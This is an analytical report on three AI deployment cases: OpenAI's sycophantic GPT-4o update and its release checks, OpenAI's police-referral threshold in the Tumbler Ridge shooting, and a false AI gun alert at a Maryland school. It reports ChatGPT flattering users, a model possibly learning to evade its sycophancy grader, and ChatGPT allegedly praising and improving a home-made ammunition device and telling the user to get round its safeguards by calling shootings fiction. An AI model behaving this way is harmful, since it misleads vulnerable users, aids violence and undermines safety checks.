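Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations that tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. These tests could detect, for example, that an update had made the model worse at algebra. They could in principle have caught sycophancy too, but OpenAI later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough.

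The safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly tested how the model responded to malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who wants encouragement for a bad idea isn't malicious, so a model could refuse every request for help with a crime and still give this person terrible advice. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but mainly used them to track progress. For its most advanced models, it also checked for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make bioweapons, and asked people to attack the model in search of weaknesses, but neither exercise has much to do with flattery.

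OpenAI also ran spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks". Experts who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, spent time talking to the new version. This was the only check before release that could reveal a fault nobody had thought to write a test for. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

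The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

No evaluation in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of the process. Like the imaginary insurer's tests, the offline evaluations had little chance of detecting the fault.

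The A/B test arguably favored sycophancy. If people enjoy flattery, a sycophantic update will get better ratings than an otherwise identical one that isn't sycophantic, so good ratings are, if anything, weak evidence of sycophancy. OpenAI had also just begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts them, so a good result adds little independent evidence that the model has improved.

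### The decision to launch

OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the update, which had good test results but left its experts vaguely uneasy. It launched the update because the signals from users were positive.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, give a more complicated account. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. One that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests, where users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

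That is hard to reconcile with the postmortem's statement that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the formal test reports mentioned only tone while the team used the word "sycophancy" among themselves. The difference matters for the adequacy question, because launching despite a vague complaint is a more forgivable mistake than launching after the company's own specialists have named the fault.

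Even the vague complaint is hard to assess from outside. If testers say that half of all updates feel slightly off, and nearly all of those turn out fine, the remark is a poor reason to cancel a launch. The postmortem doesn't show how often testers made such remarks or how often they were right. But OpenAI had options besides launching or cancelling, such as taking a few more days to test for the fault. It had reason to do so before the launch, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the rival company Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

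### How OpenAI judged its own launch

The postmortem calls the launch "the wrong call", although the update had gone through every step of the release process. Boeing stressed that the 737 MAX had followed procedure, but OpenAI used the update's good test results to explain its mistake and then criticised the tests. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, likened the document to a good postmortem of a service outage. He thought the biggest error was overruling the vibe checks on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests.

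The review examined the update's outcome, but only in part. It describes how the model behaved and why that could be dangerous for someone's mental health, but gives no estimate of how many people got harmful replies or what they did next. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told users that they had received such replies, who had authorised the release, and what score would have stopped it. The postmortem contains no answers to these questions. In keeping with the blameless style, it mostly refers to the decision-makers as "we", and a reader cannot tell whether the people who favoured launching were also responsible for increasing use of the product.

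The harm is difficult to estimate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of these conversations began before the April update and others took place after the rollback, so the cases are evidence about ChatGPT in 2025 more generally, not only about a version that was in use for less than a week.

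### The promised remedies

OpenAI listed six improvements, most of them new procedure:

- It would formally consider behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking on qualitative signals even when A/B results looked good.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before the general release.
- Spot checks would count for more in the final decision.
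- Offline evaluations and A/B tests would improve. Separately, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- Better tests would measure how well models followed the Model Spec.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Adding new procedure after a bad outcome is reasonable if the procedure would have changed the result. A sycophancy evaluation might well have, since it would have given the worried testers a number to set against the A/B results. The blocking commitment addresses the decision itself, but leaves open how many testers must object, how strongly, and who decides whether their objections are serious enough. A manager could formally consider a complaint, reject it and launch, and an auditor would have trouble proving that anyone had broken the commitment.

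### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI has kept its promise about communication in at least some cases. In August 2025 it announced that it was adding small touches such as "Good question" to the replies of GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* said the company had not explained how praising users' inputs differed from sycophancy. In 2026 OpenAI announced an update meant to make another model's answers more natural and reduce long bulleted lists (The Decoder, 2026). It might once have made such a change without telling anyone.

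OpenAI also began measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model in August, includes a sycophancy test on which lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, the chat model gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is much better evidence than anything in the April release, because OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly rather than whether people enjoyed the replies.

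GPT-5's sycophancy test scores call for some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If a similar method produced both sets of scores, the model may have learned to avoid the sycophancy the grader detects while keeping subtler forms. The thumbs ratings had the same weakness when OpenAI used them for both training and testing.

After that, OpenAI rarely published sycophancy scores. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has none, and neither do the safety sections of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) or *GPT-5.6* (2026). The last of these covers the model that became ChatGPT's default for free users in August 2026. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders can't compare results across releases.

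These reports do cover two related problems. For an October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and introduced tests of how the model responds to signs of delusion or mania and to unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The scores below, from the GPT-5.1 report and the later GPT-5.2 report, show the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
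|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the August version's low score. Still, GPT-5 launched with good sycophancy scores but a serious weakness in a closely related area that its launch report did not measure. OpenAI said in that report that it was working on tests for this area, and it had them ready two months later.

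There is much less evidence that OpenAI has acted on its blocking commitment. The company is not publicly known to have blocked or reversed a later release because of sycophancy. This is only weak evidence that the commitment has had no effect, since a release blocked internally might leave no public trace, and later models may have been good enough to release. Two launches do show how the company handles mixed signals on related problems.

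OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 although it did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, both in the offline test and, with low statistical confidence, in live use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT had declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This does not show that the goal influenced the launch, but the commitment to block launches is of little use unless OpenAI keeps it under such pressure.

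The August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. In long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of its messages violated OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but released the model anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in live experiments and would investigate the discrepancy.

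This looks a little like April 2025, when OpenAI also gave good live results more weight than a warning. The live experiments were better this time, because OpenAI was looking for bad responses and not only for satisfied users. But OpenAI had warned in its GPT-5.1 report that undesirable responses in sensitive conversations are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the estimates have wide error bars. Finding no increase is therefore not strong evidence that there was none. OpenAI may have been right to launch, but its published figures aren't enough to tell.

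A newer check might reduce this uncertainty. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI removed identifying details from real conversations, had the new model write the final reply in each, and counted the problems in those replies (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts made this way with what happened after launch, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The method tests a model on real user requests and doesn't need thumbs ratings. But someone still has to decide which problems to count, and the study covered only models that reason before answering, unlike GPT-4o.

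OpenAI has also allowed some behavioural tests to block a model's use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that could block the model even from wider use inside the company. OpenAI introduced these as part of tighter controls on a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are weak evidence of whether the company would hold back a chatbot for being too agreeable.

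Independent measurements are less encouraging than the GPT-5 figures. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including several from OpenAI, on decisions that people were facing. Every model gave more reasons for the person's initial leaning than against it, and on average every model flattered and agreed with people. None of the three measures showed a trend towards more sycophancy over time, but two showed no significant decline either. These results don't contradict OpenAI's figures, because a model can stop overpraising cereal cafes and still give a one-sided list of reasons, but they suggest that the industry has not solved the broader problem.

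### Whether the rollback was enough

OpenAI arguably needed fewer new procedures than it promised. It noticed the fault within three days and was reversing the update on the fifth day. In its postmortem, the company accepts that tests will not catch everything and that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems. Every extra check delays improvements for hundreds of millions of people, and software engineers often prefer a quick release and a quick reversal to months of testing.

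But a rollback only restores the previous version, which had the same fault to some degree. Fortune quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to one of these, released in March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its release process had no sycophancy test, so it had no ready way to weigh those gains against the flattery.

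Reversing a release also fixes outages better than it fixes bad advice. When an engineer undoes a faulty release, most users carry on as before. But someone who stopped taking medication after a chatbot encouraged it may not start again, even after the company changes the model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of exposure could matter. The objection has some force against volunteer trials and extra approvals, which take time, but very little against an automated sycophancy test.

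The April fault was also unusually easy to spot, because the flattery was absurd enough for people to post it online as a joke. OpenAI can't rely on complaints to reveal sycophancy that users enjoy. Quartz (2026) reports that when OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, users had started petitions to bring it back, and some called it a best friend.

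## The Tumbler Ridge account and the police-referral threshold

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for "furtherance of violent activities" but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said her account had not met its threshold for reporting a user to the police. Later that month, it said it had since loosened its criteria and would now report the same account.

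### What OpenAI has confirmed and what others allege

Most of the confirmed sequence of events comes from a letter that Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral. Van Rootselaar also used a second account, although OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back. The company discovered this account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

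Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had considered in 2025 whether to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

What she typed and how staff reacted are less certain. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relies on people familiar with the matter, describes several days of messages about scenarios involving gun violence. It reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter mentions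 no disagreement.

British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's review team recommended a referral and that company leaders rejected the advice, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. No court has tested this allegation. It is more serious than the Journal's claim because, if true, the people whose job was to judge such accounts had decided that this one should be referred to the police.

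The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles about ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar, published by the American magazine Mother Jones in autumn 2026. ChatGPT reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute", and later advised her on making it work better. It also reportedly told her that she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If the exchanges about the device took place before the ban, OpenAI's reviewers may have had access to evidence of a home-made weapon part. If they took place on the second account, the bigger failure was not detecting that a banned user had returned.

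### What "did not meet our threshold" explains

OpenAI told the Associated Press that its threshold for police referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning. This addresses only whether OpenAI followed its procedure, not whether the decision was correct. By the company's account, people reviewed the messages, compared them with the rule and did what it required.

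The explanation may well be literally correct. The attack came about eight months after the ban. Unless Van Rootselaar was already close to acting in June 2025, her attack was not imminent then, and a careful reviewer could have applied the rule correctly without referring her. A rule that requires imminence will tend to miss people who take most of a year to act. But there are decent reasons for requiring it, since nobody can predict very well what a stranger will do months later, and police can do more about a plan with a date than about a general worry.

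Outsiders can't easily confirm that OpenAI followed its rule. The imaginary insurer's engineer could check whether a score was above 95%, but "credible" and "imminent" require judgment, and employees reportedly disagreed after looking at the same messages. OpenAI also described its threshold in terms of risk but its finding in terms of planning. Someone can be a risk without typing out a plan, so a reviewer who looked only for a plan would have applied a stricter test than the one OpenAI described. The statement may just have been loosely worded under pressure, and the internal criteria may have been more precise.

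If the province's allegation is true, whether leaders followed procedure also depends on who had the authority to decide. The rules may have let leaders overrule the review team, in which case they followed procedure but may still have made a bad decision.

As with the testers who disliked the GPT-4o update, it would help to know how often the worried employees were right. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year and that staff pushed for more at one meeting. If the employees had wanted to report hundreds of other users who never hurt anyone, their concern about Van Rootselaar would be weaker evidence that leaders should have listened.

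### The looser criteria

O'Leary's letter also said that "several months ago" OpenAI had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its criteria for referring accounts to police. OpenAI had made the criteria more flexible, she wrote, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

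This bears on the adequacy question, which Boeing avoided in its letter about the 737 MAX. The old criteria apparently gave a lot of weight to details that an attacker has no reason to share with a chatbot. Someone could have noticed that weakness in June 2025 without knowing about the shooting, because it concerns how people use chatbots in general. Whether OpenAI should have noticed it depends on what the company had learned from earlier cases, and O'Leary did not describe any.

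OpenAI changed its rule "several months" before 26 February, which was before the shooting, so it had found fault with the old rule without hindsight. But this also means that for some time before the attack, OpenAI had criteria under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, and it still did not report her. It evidently had information about her first account, since it gave the police information after the shooting.

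O'Leary wrote about what would happen if OpenAI discovered the account now, which leaves open whether anyone reopened old cases when the criteria changed. Rereading every banned account might have been an enormous job, but OpenAI could probably have reread the few that staff and leaders had debated, reportedly including this one. All of this relies on a vague phrase, which OpenAI could clarify by publishing the date the criteria changed.

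The claim that OpenAI would now refer the account also needs checking, because whoever made that judgment knew what Van Rootselaar had done, and hindsight bias can make old messages look more alarming. OpenAI could remove the names from 200 old cases, include this one, and ask reviewers to apply the new criteria without telling them the outcomes. (It might struggle to find reviewers who had not read about Tumbler Ridge.)

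The published rule has hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and pass a limited number on for deeper investigation under "structured criteria". The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That threshold is very close to the one it described in February, yet OpenAI says the same messages would now meet it. The change must be mainly in how much evidence reviewers need before they call a risk imminent and credible, and outsiders can't see that from the rule.

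O'Leary made other commitments, including direct points of contact with Canadian police, periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems, and better detection of banned users who return. Better detection may matter about as much as the referral rule. If OpenAI bans a dangerous user without telling anyone, then fails to link her new account to the old one, reviewers lose the history that made her a concern.

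The new criteria would have caught this account, but so would a rule of reporting every flagged user. Catching it is therefore not enough to show that the new criteria are better.

### Why one missed attack cannot settle the rule

Suppose reviewers at an imaginary chatbot company examine 10,000 flagged accounts a year, and five of these belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 1% of the harmless accounts and 20% of the dangerous ones to the police. Under a looser rule, those rates rise to 10% and 80%.

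| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless users referred (of 9,995) | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Future attackers referred (of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| Future attackers missed | 4 | 1 |
| Share of referrals who are future attackers | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The looser rule refers three more attackers and about 900 more harmless people, or 300 for each extra attacker. Under both rules, about 99% or more of the people referred are harmless. This is because attackers are rare, at one flagged account in 2,000, and not because the reviewers are careless. Even a small error rate among the other accounts produces far more referrals of harmless people than of attackers.

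Now suppose that someone the company reviewed but did not refer kills several people. If the five cases are independent, the chance of at least one such miss in a year is:

P(at least one miss | strict rule) = 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

P(at least one miss | looser rule) = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The company should expect to miss an attacker in most years under either rule. The looser rule would still miss at least one in two years out of three, so anyone who treats a single miss as proof that the strict rule is wrong would have to reject the looser rule in those years too. Only a rule that referred nearly everyone would meet their standard.

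Reviewers can learn something from a miss when nobody has measured how often misses happen, as at the imaginary insurer. But even someone who knew every figure in the table would have to decide whether finding three more attackers is worth reporting 900 more harmless people.

That decision depends on the harm an attack does (H), the average harm of referring a harmless person (c), and the chance that a referral prevents an attack (q). The looser rule is better if

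3 × q × H > 900 × c, which simplifies to H > 300 × c / q.

If police stop half of the attackers referred to them, the looser rule is better as long as an attack is more than 600 times as bad as a needless referral. If they stop one in twenty, an attack has to be more than 6,000 times as bad. Most people would surely think a school shooting is worse than 6,000 awkward phone calls from a police officer. They might hesitate if some of those referrals ended with armed officers at the door of someone in a mental health crisis. Many of the attacks would also be far less deadly than the one in Tumbler Ridge.

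To choose between real rules, a reviewer would need several kinds of data:

- how many flagged accounts the company reviews, and how many it refers under each version of its criteria;
- what the police found and did after each referral, including any harm to people who turned out to be harmless;
- how many users whom the company reviewed but did not refer went on to commit violence, which would require matching its records with police records and would raise privacy problems of its own;
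- how both rules classify the same old cases when reviewers don't know what happened next.

Very little of this is public. The reported 15 to 30 referrals a year are hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts OpenAI reviewed. OpenAI also reports that it received 75 government requests for user content, 224 for other user data and 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, but these requests came from the authorities, so they don't show how often OpenAI contacted the police. O'Leary's letter includes a commitment to work on transparency about reports to the police, so better figures may follow.

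With five attackers a year, even complete records from one company would give only a rough estimate of how many a rule misses. For a better estimate, several companies would probably have to pool their cases, or one would have to collect them for years.

### The privacy case for a high threshold

The main argument for a strict rule is that it spares the extra 900 harmless people from referral. OpenAI wrote in its April post that people discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are following the news, feeling frightened or angry, or writing fiction. A referral gives the police a conversation the user thought was private, without a judge having to find grounds for a search. The user may be young or unwell, and may never learn why an officer called. O'Leary stressed the privacy of the "vast majority" of users, who do nothing wrong, and OpenAI's legal team reportedly argued for privacy in the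 internal debate over referrals.

A low threshold for police referral could also make people less safe. Someone who wants help with violent thoughts may not mention them to ChatGPT if doing so could lead to a referral, or may turn to a service that nobody monitors. ChatGPT then could not calm them down or suggest a crisis line. It is unclear how many people would react this way, but they could easily outnumber the few attackers whom a lower threshold would find.

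The privacy argument is also a useful corrective because needless referrals attract so little attention. Only the user and a few officers may know about a pointless police visit. A missed attack can make international news, so public pressure afterwards will almost always favour a lower threshold for referral, whether or not it is better.

Still, by the time anyone at OpenAI considered a referral, software had scanned Van Rootselaar's conversations and staff had reviewed them. Keeping the conversations from the police protected what was left of her privacy. That protection had some value, but less than it would have had if nobody had seen the conversations.

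AI companies can also take steps short of calling the police. In autumn 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls. If it detects signs of acute distress in a teenager, it may alert parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults nominate a trusted contact. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor, according to the ruling on her chat logs. OpenAI had neither feature when it banned her. Even if it had, they might have made no difference, because someone has to set them up beforehand. But they could help with users whose chats are worrying and who don't seem dangerous enough to report.

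### What the police already knew

Other organisations also had warnings. The Associated Press reported that Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with police. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) adds that officers had gone to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also apparently used Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, to make a game simulating a mass shooting at a mall, and had posted about guns on Reddit.

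Anna Lilly, a communications professional whose children have needed mental health care, argued in Daily Hive's *Before suing OpenAI, B.C. Government needs to look in the mirror* that the province was scapegoating the company. She wanted a full public inquiry into whether Van Rootselaar had received proper care and whether anyone could have intervened earlier. She did not oppose legal action but thought the government should meet the standard of accountability it demanded of OpenAI.

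The police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar and had not stopped her, which weakens the claim that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Still, failures by public bodies would not excuse a failure by OpenAI.

But the police history is also an argument for a lower threshold. OpenAI had the messages but could not look up police records, and the police had not seen the messages. In the invented example, a user referred under the looser rule has a 0.4% chance of being a future attacker. Suppose the police find a history of incidents that is 20 times as common among future attackers as among other referred users. The odds for a user with that history rise from about 4:1,000 to 80:1,000, a probability of about 7%. Officers could use a records search to decide which referrals deserve a visit, and most of the harmless users might never hear from them. That would make the looser rule much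 less harmful, provided the police searched first and did not keep the other reports indefinitely.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's replies

Victims' families and survivors are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims in September 2026. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia Premier David Eby blamed the company for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation and calling that inexcusable and disgraceful.

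On 21 September, the province announced that it had filed its own lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco. Its central claim is that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is easy to accept because it is only a claim about what "could" have happened, but it leaves most of the dispute unresolved. To show that a call probably would have prevented the shooting, the province would need evidence of what the police would have done in June 2025 and whether their response would still have made a difference eight months later.

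The province also alleges that ChatGPT had a record of validating users in crisis and producing prohibited content. If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar or helped her with weapons, OpenAI would have to answer for that even if its reviewers had applied the best possible threshold for police referral. The company's first explanation covered only the decision not to call the police. A complete review would also have to examine what ChatGPT did.

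OpenAI's fullest response to the outcome has been an apology that Sam Altman wrote to the community in April 2026. He said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, a decision it had explained two months earlier as consistent with its rules. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) quotes him as saying that an apology was needed "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss".

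*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions asking the California court to dismiss the victims' and families' claims so that British Columbia's courts can hear them. OpenAI argued that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report to police. Both points seem fair, because most witnesses to OpenAI's decision are probably in California, while most of the other witnesses are in Canada.

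The motions don't defend the decision itself, but OpenAI's response to another lawsuit suggests one defence it might use. A woman is suing the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had reviewed the account and banned it. Whether following its own threshold would protect OpenAI is a separate legal question.

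### The dispute over the chat logs

Outsiders can't judge the referral decision without knowing what OpenAI's reviewers saw, and the company resisted disclosing this for most of 2026. Sharma said OpenAI had refused the province's request for Van Rootselaar's chat history.

*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a similar experience for the province's privacy commissioner. In February, the commissioner's office asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its products' interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its responses might influence behaviour, so it may not examine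 the referral threshold closely even if the commissioner wins.

OpenAI also asked the Californian court to keep the logs sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against it on 3 December 2026. She found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual access to court records, and had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley thought a blanket seal was especially inappropriate because the media had already published many of the messages.

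She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, with narrow redactions. The conversations about weapons and explosives will stay out of public view while the two sides work out a proposal for sealing them. That exception is sensible because publishing those conversations could help someone make explosives, but it may also remove some of the messages most relevant to whether Van Rootselaar's plans looked credible.

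The dates on the logs should let readers separate what she wrote before the ban from what she wrote afterwards. Readers will be able to compare the earlier messages with OpenAI's threshold, but they will know about the shooting and won't see the other accounts that reviewers examined that month. If dozens of harmless users wrote similar things, the decision would look more reasonable than it does from her messages alone. Readers would also need internal notes or testimony, not just the logs, to learn why OpenAI's leaders decided as they did.

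### The coroner's inquest

Jatinder Baidwan, British Columbia's chief coroner, has ordered a public inquest with a jury of five to seven people. It will examine "systemic and procedural issues" and recommend ways to prevent similar deaths, so it can consider whether the rules were adequate as well as whether people followed them, and can look at public bodies as well as OpenAI. *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (Depner, 2026) reports that the inquest will cover how the mental health and public safety systems work together and how Van Rootselaar obtained guns. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that it will also cover the role of AI.

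The inquest has to wait for the police investigation, and the province's public safety minister wants the results of both before deciding on the wider inquiry that Lilly proposed. Baidwan may not get OpenAI's internal notes. According to Particle.news' *B.C. Orders Coroner's Inquest Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*, he has said he has no power to compel the company to take part.

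## The false gun alert at a Baltimore County school

On 20 October 2025, police drew guns on 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. An AI camera system had flagged him as possibly holding a gun, but the officers found only an empty Doritos bag. School and police officials had already reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it, but it reached the police anyway. This differs from the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, in which OpenAI never passed its reviewers' concerns to the police.

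The system comes from Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. The school district introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Some details of the incident come only from this lawsuit, and no court has tested them. According to the summary of the lawsuit in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," and another thanked the students for not running away. Soon after the incident,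 Allen had given The Baltimore Banner a similar account of his own treatment.

### From the camera to the police

Omnilert's software estimates how likely an object is to be a gun. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the company's monitoring staff review the images before anyone at the school sees them. According to the lawsuit, the estimate for Allen was 90%. The monitoring staff forwarded the alert at 7:04 p.m. to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the county police.

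The district's trained safety staff then had to decide whether the threat was real. If they validate an alert, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody takes further action. The district's executive director of school safety, its safety manager and a police department representative looked at the images and cancelled the alert by 7:06. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) said in a joint statement with the police that other staff receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes".

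The school's principal, one of those other staff, opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. She did not notice that a cancellation had arrived. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The district expects administrators to work directly with its central security office instead. She told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff, but it is unclear whether she did so before or after calling the officer. If she tried them first and nobody answered, the problem was that safety staff could not be reached, rather than that she ignored the rule.

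The lawsuit alleges that she sent the officer a screenshot from the original alert. If so, she probably removed the best chance of correcting the mistake, because a screenshot doesn't update to show the alert's current status, which Omnilert's notifications can include.

Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local police precinct. The district later reminded resource officers of its after-school procedures, which suggests that it saw room for improvement here too. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to what the district calls a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description leaves out the doubt in the original alert, as well as the facts that software had made the identification and reviewers had rejected it. The officer who allegedly said "It's the Omnilert" evidently knew or guessed where the report came from, but by then the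 police had finished searching the students.

A police department representative had helped to cancel the alert, and ten people from the department were on the distribution list. But according to Simpson, the officers who went to the school had not seen the cancellation. They had some reason to be cautious if they believed they were approaching an armed person. One of the questions before the court is whether that justified handcuffing and searching four teenagers.

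### What "working as intended" could mean

In the days after the incident, spokespeople for Omnilert and the district defended the technology. School officials said it was "working as intended", in The Baltimore Banner's words. Omnilert has maintained that its system operated as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review.

There is a reasonable case for this. A detector that rarely misses a gun will also flag many harmless objects, so one false alarm doesn't show that it is broken. A lower threshold for police referral would likewise catch more harmless ChatGPT users. Omnilert's customers accept false alarms because people are supposed to screen them out. On this view, the software flagged something ambiguous, the company's staff passed it on, and the district's staff dismissed it within two minutes.

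Making the detector less sensitive could also be dangerous. Omnilert faces another lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. In that suit, an injured student alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the gunman's weapon before he fired. That claim is also untested, but a district that raised its alert threshold in response to Kenwood would presumably miss more guns.

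Still, this defence covers only the first two minutes of a 19-minute sequence. It also makes the rest of the sequence more important, because if a detector produces false alarms by design, cancelling them is routine, and the school needs a very reliable way to keep a cancelled alert cancelled. At Kenwood, the detector and the reviewers could both do what their designers expected while the response as a whole failed. The 737 MAX panel found a similar problem with changes to the aircraft that looked acceptable separately.

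It is also unclear what the word "system" covers. When Omnilert announced the Baltimore County installation, it described a product that could identify threats, verify detections and notify police within seconds. If the system includes verification and the police response, it did not work as intended at Kenwood, because armed officers responded to an alert that the verifiers had rejected.

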